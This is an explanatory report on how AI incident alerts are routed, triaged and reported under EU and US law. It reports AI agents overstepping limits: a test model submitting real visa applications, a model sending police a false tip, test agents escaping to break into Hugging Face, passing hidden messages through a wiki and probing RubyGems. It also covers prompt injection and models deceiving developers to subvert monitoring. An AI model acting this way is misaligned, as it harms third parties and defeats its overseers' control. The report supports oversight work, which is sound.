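# How AI incident alerts reach, or miss, the people who can act on them

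## What an AI incident alert is and who may need to receive it

An AI incident alert is a message reporting that an AI system has caused harm, nearly caused harm or been misused, sent to someone outside the team that noticed the problem. It may be a form on a regulator's website, an email to a software company's security desk, a call to the police or a customer's complaint. Alerts are needed because the people who notice a problem often can't control the system behind it, while the company or agency that can may not see the damage. Routing means deciding who should receive an alert and getting it to them. Triage is the initial assessment of whether the alert is genuine, how severe the problem is and who should handle it. Escalation means passing an alert to a body with more authority or wider reach.

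An incident can warrant an alert even without a break-in or a malicious user, as in a case described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A model that the US company Anthropic was testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model went to the State Department's website and used the real form instead. It submitted 20 unfinished visa applications, some in May and some in August. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had stayed secure, but it plainly had an interest in knowing what had happened.

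### The events that start an alert

In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, proposed sorting incidents by the AI's role. The AI is the object of an incident when someone attacks it, and the subject when its misuse or malfunction causes harm. A malfunction is a failure without malicious intent, such as when the system invents facts, reinforces a user's delusion through flattery, or breaks down while helping to run a power grid. In misuse, a person uses a working system for harmful purposes, as when a state-backed group runs a hacking campaign through several accounts with one AI company.

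A software vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. For example, an AI assistant may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a document it reads (prompt injection). Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, distinguish vulnerabilities, which are conditions of a system, from incidents, which are events that caused harm or could have. An alert can therefore arrive before anything has happened, while there is still time to fix the vulnerability quietly.

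These categories overlap. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) argues that misuse becomes a security matter once a company has put guardrails on a model it hosts. A user who gets the model to comply with a request it is supposed to refuse has defeated a safeguard, so the same conversation may concern both the staff who ban abusive users and the staff who fix security holes.

The visa applications don't fit neatly into any of this, and in October 2026 three US agencies named such events "control incidents". The term comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, by NIST, NSA and CISA, whose title uses the present administration's term for AI. In a control incident, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, step by step) takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits or weaken human oversight.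 "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instruction falls under a different heading. The agencies distinguish control incidents, where the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system is the target. An event can be both if an agent breaks into another company's servers without any instruction to do so.

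A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Definitions differ on whether it counts as an incident. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), which summarises a closed discussion among 36 experts, distinguishes damage-centred definitions, which require proven harm, from concern-centred ones, which include near misses and hazards. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) uses "AI incident" for actual harm and "AI hazard" for potential harm.

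*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main definitions and finds the same split in law and public databases. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is based mainly on harm that has already occurred. California's "critical safety incident", which New York has adopted, is mostly based on this too, but it includes certain cases of a model deceiving its developer before anyone is hurt. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also accepts near harm. A control incident doesn't require a victim, so an event like the visa applications can be a full incident in Washington's terms but only a hazard in the OECD's. Staff who use a narrow definition may sincerely conclude that they have nothing to report. A broad definition has a different drawback, which the experts at the Future Society's meeting called noise.

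### Who can see what, and who can act

The developer, called the provider in EU law, is the company that builds an AI model or system. It knows the technology best and has the strongest tools. Sidhu and colleagues describe how developers run fast automated filters on their models' inputs and outputs, then slower checks on flagged conversations and stored logs. Developers can change the model, tighten a filter, suspend an account or withdraw a product, but they seldom see what a user did with the model's answer.

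That is visible to the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or service. A deployer can switch the tool off on its own premises, but it usually cannot inspect the model. Often it buys the tool from a vendor that built it on another company's model. According to the Future Society, confidentiality terms typically prevent these companies from seeing each other's data. After something goes wrong, nobody can trace where the fault began, and each company can plausibly say that it began elsewhere.

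Affected third parties are people or organisations harmed by an AI system they neither built nor chose to use, such as a firm whose website an AI agent attacks or someone whose face appears in a faked video. They may see the damage before anyone else does. They can repair their own systems, and they can complain if they can find out whom to contact.

A computer emergency response team (CERT) receives, coordinates and answers reports of computer security problems for a country, a sector or an organisation. Because it receives reports from many places, it may recognise that several break-ins are part of one campaign, and it can warn other likely targets. It generally cannot order a company to do anything, and it does not usually handle problems such as a chatbot's bad medical advice. The police can investigate people, gather evidence and respond to a threat to life, but they cannot repair a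 model.

Regulators can demand documents, order corrections and impose fines, within limits that differ from country to country. Much of what they know comes from company filings and public complaints. An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and advises on its risks, works more closely with the technology but usually has no power to enforce rules. The Future Society calls this a structural gap, because regulators lack the best technical knowledge, which is held by bodies that cannot enforce rules. One reason for the gap is that developers let the institutes test unreleased models voluntarily, and might stop if the institutes could punish them.

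Public databases collect press reports and accept submissions from anyone. They cannot stop an incident in progress, but others can use them to look for patterns afterwards. This list is simplified. McGregor named roughly a hundred organisations that already keep or share records relevant to AI incidents, including about 19 industry centres for exchanging security information and about nine bodies for online and child safety.

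### The steps of an alert, and how to time them

An alert starts when a monitor, an employee or a victim detects a problem. Someone then classifies it by judging whether it is real, what kind of event it is and how serious it is. The next step is to find the responsible party, meaning whoever controls the part that failed. The finder notifies that party and anyone else at risk, and the recipient acknowledges the message. Without an acknowledgement, the sender cannot tell whether the message is under review or in a spam folder. The recipient then acts by blocking an account, correcting a setting or warning customers. If that is not enough, someone escalates the incident. Finally, the people involved share what they learned with others who run similar systems. Real cases skip steps and loop back, particularly between classifying an event and finding the responsible party.

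A formal report to a government covers only part of this sequence. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body for leading AI developers, distinguishes reporting from two other activities in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Incident reporting is one-way, typically from a company to an authority within a fixed period after the event, and is meant for oversight. Incident response happens in real time, involves the affected parties and aims to contain the incident. Information sharing is continuous and aims to prevent incidents. A company could meet its reporting duty without the victim hearing anything, and FMF warns against assuming that reporting mandates can replace the capacity to respond.

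Delay can creep in at any of these steps, and four intervals help to locate it:

- Detection delay runs from the event until the developer notices it.
- Holding time runs from the developer's noticing until its first message to an outside party.
- Pickup time runs from the sending of a message until a person at the receiving end reads it.
- Transfer time runs from that first reading until the alert reaches a body able to act on it.

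If the developer raises the alarm, the four intervals add up to the total time from the event until the news reaches someone who can act on it. The attribution gap is the time during which a victim sees an attack or fault but does not know whose AI system caused it. It overlaps with the other intervals, so it is not included in the sum.

Another episode that Anthropic disclosed shows why it is useful to separate detection delay from holding time. One of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. By Hoefer's account, Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. If those dates are right, most of the lost time was detection delay. Stricter deadlines for telling the police would have saved little time if they ran only from when the company noticed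 the tip.

### An invented case: the wrong dose

Suppose a hospital buys a drug-information assistant from a small vendor, which built it on a large developer's model. One evening the assistant recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine for a child. A pharmacist spots the error and stops the order, which makes this a near miss. The hospital knows what the assistant wrote but not why, and who needs to receive the alert depends on the cause.

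| Cause | What went wrong | Who needs the alert first | Who else should hear, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fault | The underlying model confuses two units of measurement | The developer, directly or through the vendor | Other companies whose products use the model, since they may give the same advice; the health regulator; an AI safety institute, which could test for the fault |
| Vendor setting | An update pointed the assistant to a table of adult doses | The vendor | The vendor's other hospital customers and the health regulator; the developer can do little |
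| Outside attacker | Someone planted false instructions in a document that the assistant reads | The hospital's security team and the vendor | The CERT, because other hospitals may hold the same document; the police; the developer, if the trick works on its model generally |
| Malicious user | A person with a valid login rewrote the assistant's saved instructions | The hospital's security team, which can cut off access | The police; the vendor, which can preserve logs; the developer, if the person may hold other accounts |

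All four look alike on the pharmacist's screen. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) identifies this as a general difficulty: an AI system's behaviour depends on its data, its components and where it is used, and an observer can rarely infer the cause from the symptom. The hospital may not even know which developer's model the product contains.

The hospital could wait for the vendor's diagnosis, but this would leave other hospitals exposed in the meantime. Or it could alert several parties at once and mark the cause as unknown, accepting that some of them will spend time on a problem that turns out not to be theirs. For a tenfold overdose, the wide, early alert seems clearly better. For a misspelt drug name, it would be a nuisance, and people would soon ignore alerts from a hospital that sent many like it.

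### Why people notice what monitors miss

The developer's servers may have recorded the dosing answer as a success, because a request came in and a fluent reply went out. The vendor might see only normal traffic. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see all the potential signs of harm, because they are spread across cloud providers, model developers, the companies that build on their models and the people affected. Older industries have the same problem. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which healthcare staff most often identified new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers also helped to identify some.

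One large set of figures shows who first notices AI incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. It compared hundreds of thousands of mitigated or resolved incidents in generative AI services, identified by the name of the affected service and words such as "GPT" in the incident title, with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services. Engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, and automated monitors caught the rest. In the other services, people reported only 13.7%.

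The monitors that did exist were also less reliable. For generative AI services, 11.0% of their alarms were false, compared with 3.8% for other services. Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to how new the AI services were, since nearly half were still in development or preview, and partly to monitors that engineers had adapted from other kinds of software. One monitor in the paper raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. It would miss the pharmacist's tenfold dose, because that call did not fail. The researchers call this "invalid inference", where the service returns a bad result without any error, and they note that users often have to find such cases themselves.

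Engineers also transferred more of the human-reported AI incidents between teams, 14.3% compared with about 9% of those reported by monitors. A monitor's ticket usually includes the name of the failing service, but a customer's complaint may not. Generative AI incidents took an average of 1.12 units of time to mitigate, compared with 0.65 for other incidents. (The paper omits the real durations because of Microsoft's policy.) Human reporting cannot explain all of that gap, because the AI incidents took longer even when monitors had found them.

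The 38.3% applies only partly to the alerts that matter here. It comes from one company, in the years before AI agents were common, and it includes faults reported by Microsoft's own engineers as well as by customers, so the share reported from outside is smaller by an unknown amount. The faults were also mostly reliability problems. Among the severe incidents that the researchers read closely, 49.8% were slow or degraded service, 35.7% were failed deployments and 14.5% were invalid output. Misuse and injury hardly appear. Still, people had to report more than a third of the faults in the company's own systems, which it had every reason to monitor, so the share is unlikely to be lower for harm that happens in a hospital ward or on a stranger's website.

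Sidhu and colleagues point out that some of that harm will come to light only if the person who suffers it tells someone. That person's first message may be a bug report or a call to the police. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to open channels for reports from affected third parties, though the advice is voluntary. Who should do what once such a report arrives is less settled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin published in November 2026, still listed the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

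## Whom European law requires companies to tell

The European Union's AI Act creates two routes for reporting a serious incident, neither of which includes telling the victim. Reports about high-risk AI systems go to a national authority. Reports about the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the big chatbots, go to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission (the EU's executive).

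### High-risk systems

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) in the country where the incident happened. "High-risk" is a legal category that covers AI for certain listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and triaging emergency patients, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The provider may be a small vendor that built its system on another company's model.

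The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries.

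An incident is serious if it results in death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has widely criticised this. The vagueness matters for triage because the company is the first to judge whether it has anything to report.

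A provider that does not yet understand the whole incident may send the authority an incomplete report and complete it later. It must then investigate and correct the fault, but it must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could interfere with a later inquiry into the causes.

The Act also limits how long authorities may take to respond to a provider's report. The market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving it. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect them. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it.

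Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If it cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer, so a hospital or employer would have to deal with the authority in the provider's place. Even if no harm has occurred, a deployer that has reason to think a system, used as instructed, presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the system.

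### The most capable models

Article 55 covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities "as appropriate", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

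The Act does not specify how many days that allows. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for companies that sign it. These depend on the type of harm and run from when the company becomes aware that its model played a part. The company must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

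The code also covers how developers learn of incidents. It points signatories to outside sources such as press reports and incident databases, and asks them to tell users and downstream companies where to report problems. The Commission added a reporting template in November 2025. According to act legal, the Commission makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company's lawyers to advise against reporting.

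| Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High-risk system:** disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | Provider | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 2 days |
| **High-risk system:** death | Provider | Same authority | 10 days |
| **High-risk system:** serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Provider | Same authority | 15 days |
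| **High-risk system:** serious incident that the deployer identifies | Deployer | Provider first, then importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately |
| **High-risk system:** any serious incident known to a national authority | National authority | Commission | Immediately |
| **Systemic-risk model:** disruption of critical infrastructure | Provider | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 2 days under the code |
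| **Systemic-risk model:** serious cybersecurity breach | Provider | Same | 5 days under the code |
| **Systemic-risk model:** death | Provider | Same | 10 days under the code |
| **Systemic-risk model:** serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Provider | Same | 15 days under the code |

The code lists cybersecurity breaches as a separate category. Article 73 has no equivalent, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention such breaches.

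### What applies in December 2026

Only the route to the AI Office is fully working. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Models placed on the market before August 2025 have a transition period that ends in August 2027, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises developers to check which of their models qualify.

In June 2026 the EU Council, where national governments vote, gave final approval to a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The package postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay covers the deployer's duties in Article 26. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*,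 gives the same December 2027 date for another deployer duty, assessing the system's effects on fundamental rights.

On the most natural reading, Article 73 has nothing to apply to yet. It binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus delayed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Article 73 itself is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, and copies of the Act still circulate with 2 August 2026 as its starting date.

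The Commission's guidance on Article 73 also seems to be unfinished as of early December 2026. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), that September and took comments until 7 November.

The draft describes the reporting duty as an early warning system to help authorities spot harmful patterns. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, the duty would probably miss patterns that build up gradually. The article's example is a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group split an attack into innocuous-looking tasks for the company's Claude model. The harm came from the combined tasks, so under the draft no single event would clearly require a report. This criticism could still influence the final text.

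### Duties under other laws

The delay leaves older reporting laws in place, and several of them require faster reporting. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours to the national CERT or another authority that their country has chosen. They must then send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Where appropriate, they must also tell customers whose service the incident is likely to affect.

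Under DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks, insurers and other financial firms must send a first notice to their financial supervisor within four hours of classifying a technology incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation responsible for personal data has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority about a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected, which few other rules in this section require.

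One event can trigger several of these duties, but the AI Act limits the duplication in some cases. If the provider of a system for one of the listed high-risk uses already has equivalent reporting duties under EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

When an AI agent breaks into another company, the overlap can split information about the attack between two authorities. The victim may have to alert its CERT within 24 hours, before it knows whose AI was responsible. The developer, if it has signed the code, has five days from becoming aware of its model's role to report to the AI Office. The attack may not be traced to the model until the two authorities share their information.

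In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, where organisations could report incidents under NIS2, DORA, the GDPR and some other laws. The proposal is separate from the AI amendments of June 2026, and as published it did not cover serious incidents under the AI Act. It would have spared hospitals or banks affected by an incident some duplicate forms, but it would not have connected their reports to the developer's.

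### The wrong dose under these rules

In the invented hospital example, a pharmacist caught a tenfold overdose that the drug assistant had recommended. Software that recommends doses for individual patients would normally count as a medical device, and probably as a high-risk AI system once the product rules apply in August 2028. Even then, Article 73 would apply narrowly, because for medical devices it covers only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

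Harm to health is still reported under the Medical Device Regulation, which applies today and defines a serious incident more broadly than the AI Act does. Its definition includes a malfunction that "might have led" to death or a serious deterioration in health, so the pharmacist's near miss could require a report under the regulation even though it falls outside the AI Act's definition. The vendor, as manufacturer, would have up to 15 days to report to the national authority for medical devices, or 10 if the child had died or become seriously and unexpectedly ill.

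All this assumes the product is a medical device. If the vendor sold it as a general reference work, and regulators accepted that description, it might be neither a medical device nor a high-risk system. These rules would then not require the hospital or the vendor to tell an authority about the dose.

From August 2028 the hospital, as deployer, would also have to warn the vendor and the authority about the risk and stop using the assistant, even though the child was unharmed. But this duty covers a system used according to the vendor's instructions. If someone with a valid login had rewritten the assistant's saved instructions, the hospital's lawyers could argue that the duty did not apply.

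For the other possible causes, the alert would go to different recipients. If an attacker had planted a false document and the incident was significant, NIS2 could require a warning to the CERT within 24 hours. This would be the quickest route in the example, and it would reach the body best placed to warn other hospitals.

The law would help least if the fault lay in the underlying model. The hospital has to tell only the vendor and the authorities, and Article 73 does not require the vendor to tell the model's developer. The developer's reporting deadline starts to run only when it becomes aware of its model's role, and it would probably not have to report a near miss anyway. Other companies using the same model might never hear about the error.

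### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI notified the AI Office. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to, because they don't agree on which models the duty to notify covers and which harms count.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Both could be true because of the mix of models involved. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful model that OpenAI had not released. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is available in Europe, so its provider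 must report serious incidents involving it. Regulators could not make that argument if the unreleased model alone carried out an identical breach.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, of the think tank cep, takes the opposite view of the July breach. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters therefore finds no clear channel for reporting a case like this one to the AI Office. OpenAI's account supports this view, because the company named the unreleased model as the primary driver of the intrusion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

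The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a news service on regulation, reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model leaves a supposedly sealed test and affects real systems. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Recital 97 of the Act gives some support to the Commission's reading, since it exempts a company's own model from the duties only when the model is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights.

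Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that nobody should read the Act as leaving a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Avoiding such a gap is a good reason to want a broad reading, but it does not settle what the text means. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the July breach seems enough to trigger the reporting duty. For an unreleased model acting alone, Küsters has the stronger textual argument unless the Commission's view of internal use prevails.

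The type of harm is another obstacle. Fischer and Presta (2026) say in *AI Goes Off Script* that the definition of a serious incident arguably wouldn't cover the breach, because it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. They link to Bastians and Herbosch for this, although that article's summary calls the breach reportable. The point about property is the most debatable. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, and the Act does not define when such an intrusion becomes serious harm to property.

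Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines are not binding. OpenAI, however, had signed the code of practice in full, including its five-day limit for reporting such breaches, so it had promised to report a type of event that the Act itself may not cover. A developer that had not signed could more easily argue that it did not have to report one.

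### What the AI Office did with OpenAI's reports

According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public. One of Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during testing. The Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August, when it gained the power to demand information and impose fines. It first used these powers in late August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. MLex reported that it asked more than 30 companies.

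By then more incidents were coming to light, including one in which OpenAI's agents had spent two months in the spring passing messages through a dormant German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* and The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) both report that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed receiving a report on the case. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated later in September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The Euractiv article linked to another Euractiv story, on Regnier's warning that reports are "not just a tick-box". The Next Web's article includes the same remark, so the outlets may have understood the same briefing differently. It seems more likely that OpenAI filed a report, but the public record is inconclusive.

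The same Euractiv article is clearer about a third case, in which outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, although the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, which the term's uncertain definition allows.

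In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. According to a news report that Uuk summarises, the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

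This had not become a formal investigation by 6 December, although several outlets, as well as Fischer and Presta, called it an investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

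If proceedings lead to a finding against a company, it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 also lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, therefore seems too pessimistic in telling MLex that fines are the most the AI Office can impose and that it cannot restrict models from the European market. The AI Office has real authority to act on the alerts it receives, although removing a model from sale would not by itself stop an agent inside the developer's own test environment.

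The speed of OpenAI's alerts is much harder to establish. Regnier would not say when the report on the wiki arrived, so outsiders cannot tell how long OpenAI held it or whether that met the "undue delay" standard. The law specifies who should receive a report and, for signatories of the code, the deadline for sending it, but outsiders cannot learn from it when an official opened the message or whom the official called next. Article 55 also sets no deadline for the AI Office to act, whereas Article 73 gives national authorities seven days.

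As with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, these deadlines do not speed up detection. Outside researchers, not OpenAI's monitors, found the activity on the wiki. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* adds that the EU rules do not require independent incident investigations, so the AI Office may have to rely heavily on what the developer found and chose to report.

The Commission is also not required to share the alerts it receives with countries outside the EU. Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in those countries, but only under arrangements that protect its confidentiality. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision because they expect the AI Office to receive reports that bear on American security. Sharing is optional even under such an arrangement, so an American agency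 that wants to be sure of hearing about an incident needs its own reporting rules.

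## Whom American law and federal guidance require or ask companies to tell

Reporting requirements come mainly from the states, because Congress has not passed a law requiring AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. California's reporting law took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Federal agencies have asked developers for reports and the White House has demanded them, but neither creates a legal duty.

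### What California counts as a critical safety incident

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It covers "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models. There are four kinds:

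1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

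A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

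The first three categories therefore apply only if someone is hurt or losses are enormous. A thief could copy a company's best model without triggering the reporting duty if nobody was injured. The tenfold overdose in the hospital example would not qualify either. Even if the child had died, one death would be far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and a mistaken dose is hard to describe as a loss of control, which the law does not define.

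### Where a California report goes

California requires frontier developers of any size to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large frontier developers that break the law face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which the state's Attorney General enforces. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million.

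If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has only 24 hours to disclose it to an authority "that is appropriate based on the nature of that incident". The law gives police and public safety agencies with jurisdiction as examples but names no default recipient. If a model were helping someone make a pathogen, the right authority might be the FBI, a county health department or the police in the user's town. An employee of the developer would have to choose, perhaps at night and for a place where the company has no contacts. Large developers must publish a framework that covers how they respond to critical safety incidents, so they could prepare a contact list in advance, but the law does not specifically require one.

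The 24-hour rule is also narrow, because it applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. If an agent had taken over the controls of a water plant but had not yet hurt anyone, the first three categories would not apply. Urgent notice would then be required only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes.

Cal OES runs an online portal for the 15-day reports. According to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, members of the public can also use the portal, and submissions are confidential. A report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later.

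Opening the portal to the public could help victims, but a company under attack from an AI agent would struggle to explain why the attack qualifies. It may not know that a frontier model is involved, let alone whether the model deceived its developer. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review reports from the public. The law sets no deadline for either, whereas the EU AI Act gives national authorities seven days to take measures after a report about a high-risk system.

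Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The recipients do not include the victim, other developers or foreign governments. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

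SB 53 creates two other channels that do not depend on a critical safety incident. It protects employees who work on managing catastrophic risks if they alert the Attorney General or a federal authority to a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from such a risk. It also requires large developers to send Cal OES summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. Cal OES must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to see them, and the provision that allows reports to be passed on does not mention them.

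California has not yet decided how Cal OES will sort the incident information it receives. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, lists this triage among the design choices the state faces in implementing the law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident as California but shorten the deadline to 72 hours, according to Fischer and Presta. Both laws take effect at the beginning of 2027. The RAISE Act also set up a specialised agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). California has given this work to a general emergency agency.

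In Illinois, a state agency will hold the information, and Arnold and Llerena object to limits on what it can share. They are concerned with companies' assessments of their internal use of models, not incident reports. Such an assessment might describe a model behaving deceptively without causing a reportable incident. They argue that this information would be most useful to the federal government, which has more expertise and authority in national security. California's rules on internal-use summaries raise a similar problem because they don't explicitly provide a way to share the summaries with the federal government.

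New York's shorter deadline will matter only for events that meet the definition. A developer there will have 12 fewer days than one in California to report a mass-casualty attack, but neither will have to report an agent's break-in that falls outside the four categories.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, European lawyers disagreed about whether a reporting duty could cover an unreleased model. That problem does not arise under California's SB 53, which defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not it has been released. The difficulty in California is whether the law covers this type of incident.

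Arnold and Llerena, writing shortly after the breach, ruled out the three categories that require actual harm, then examined the conditions of the fourth.

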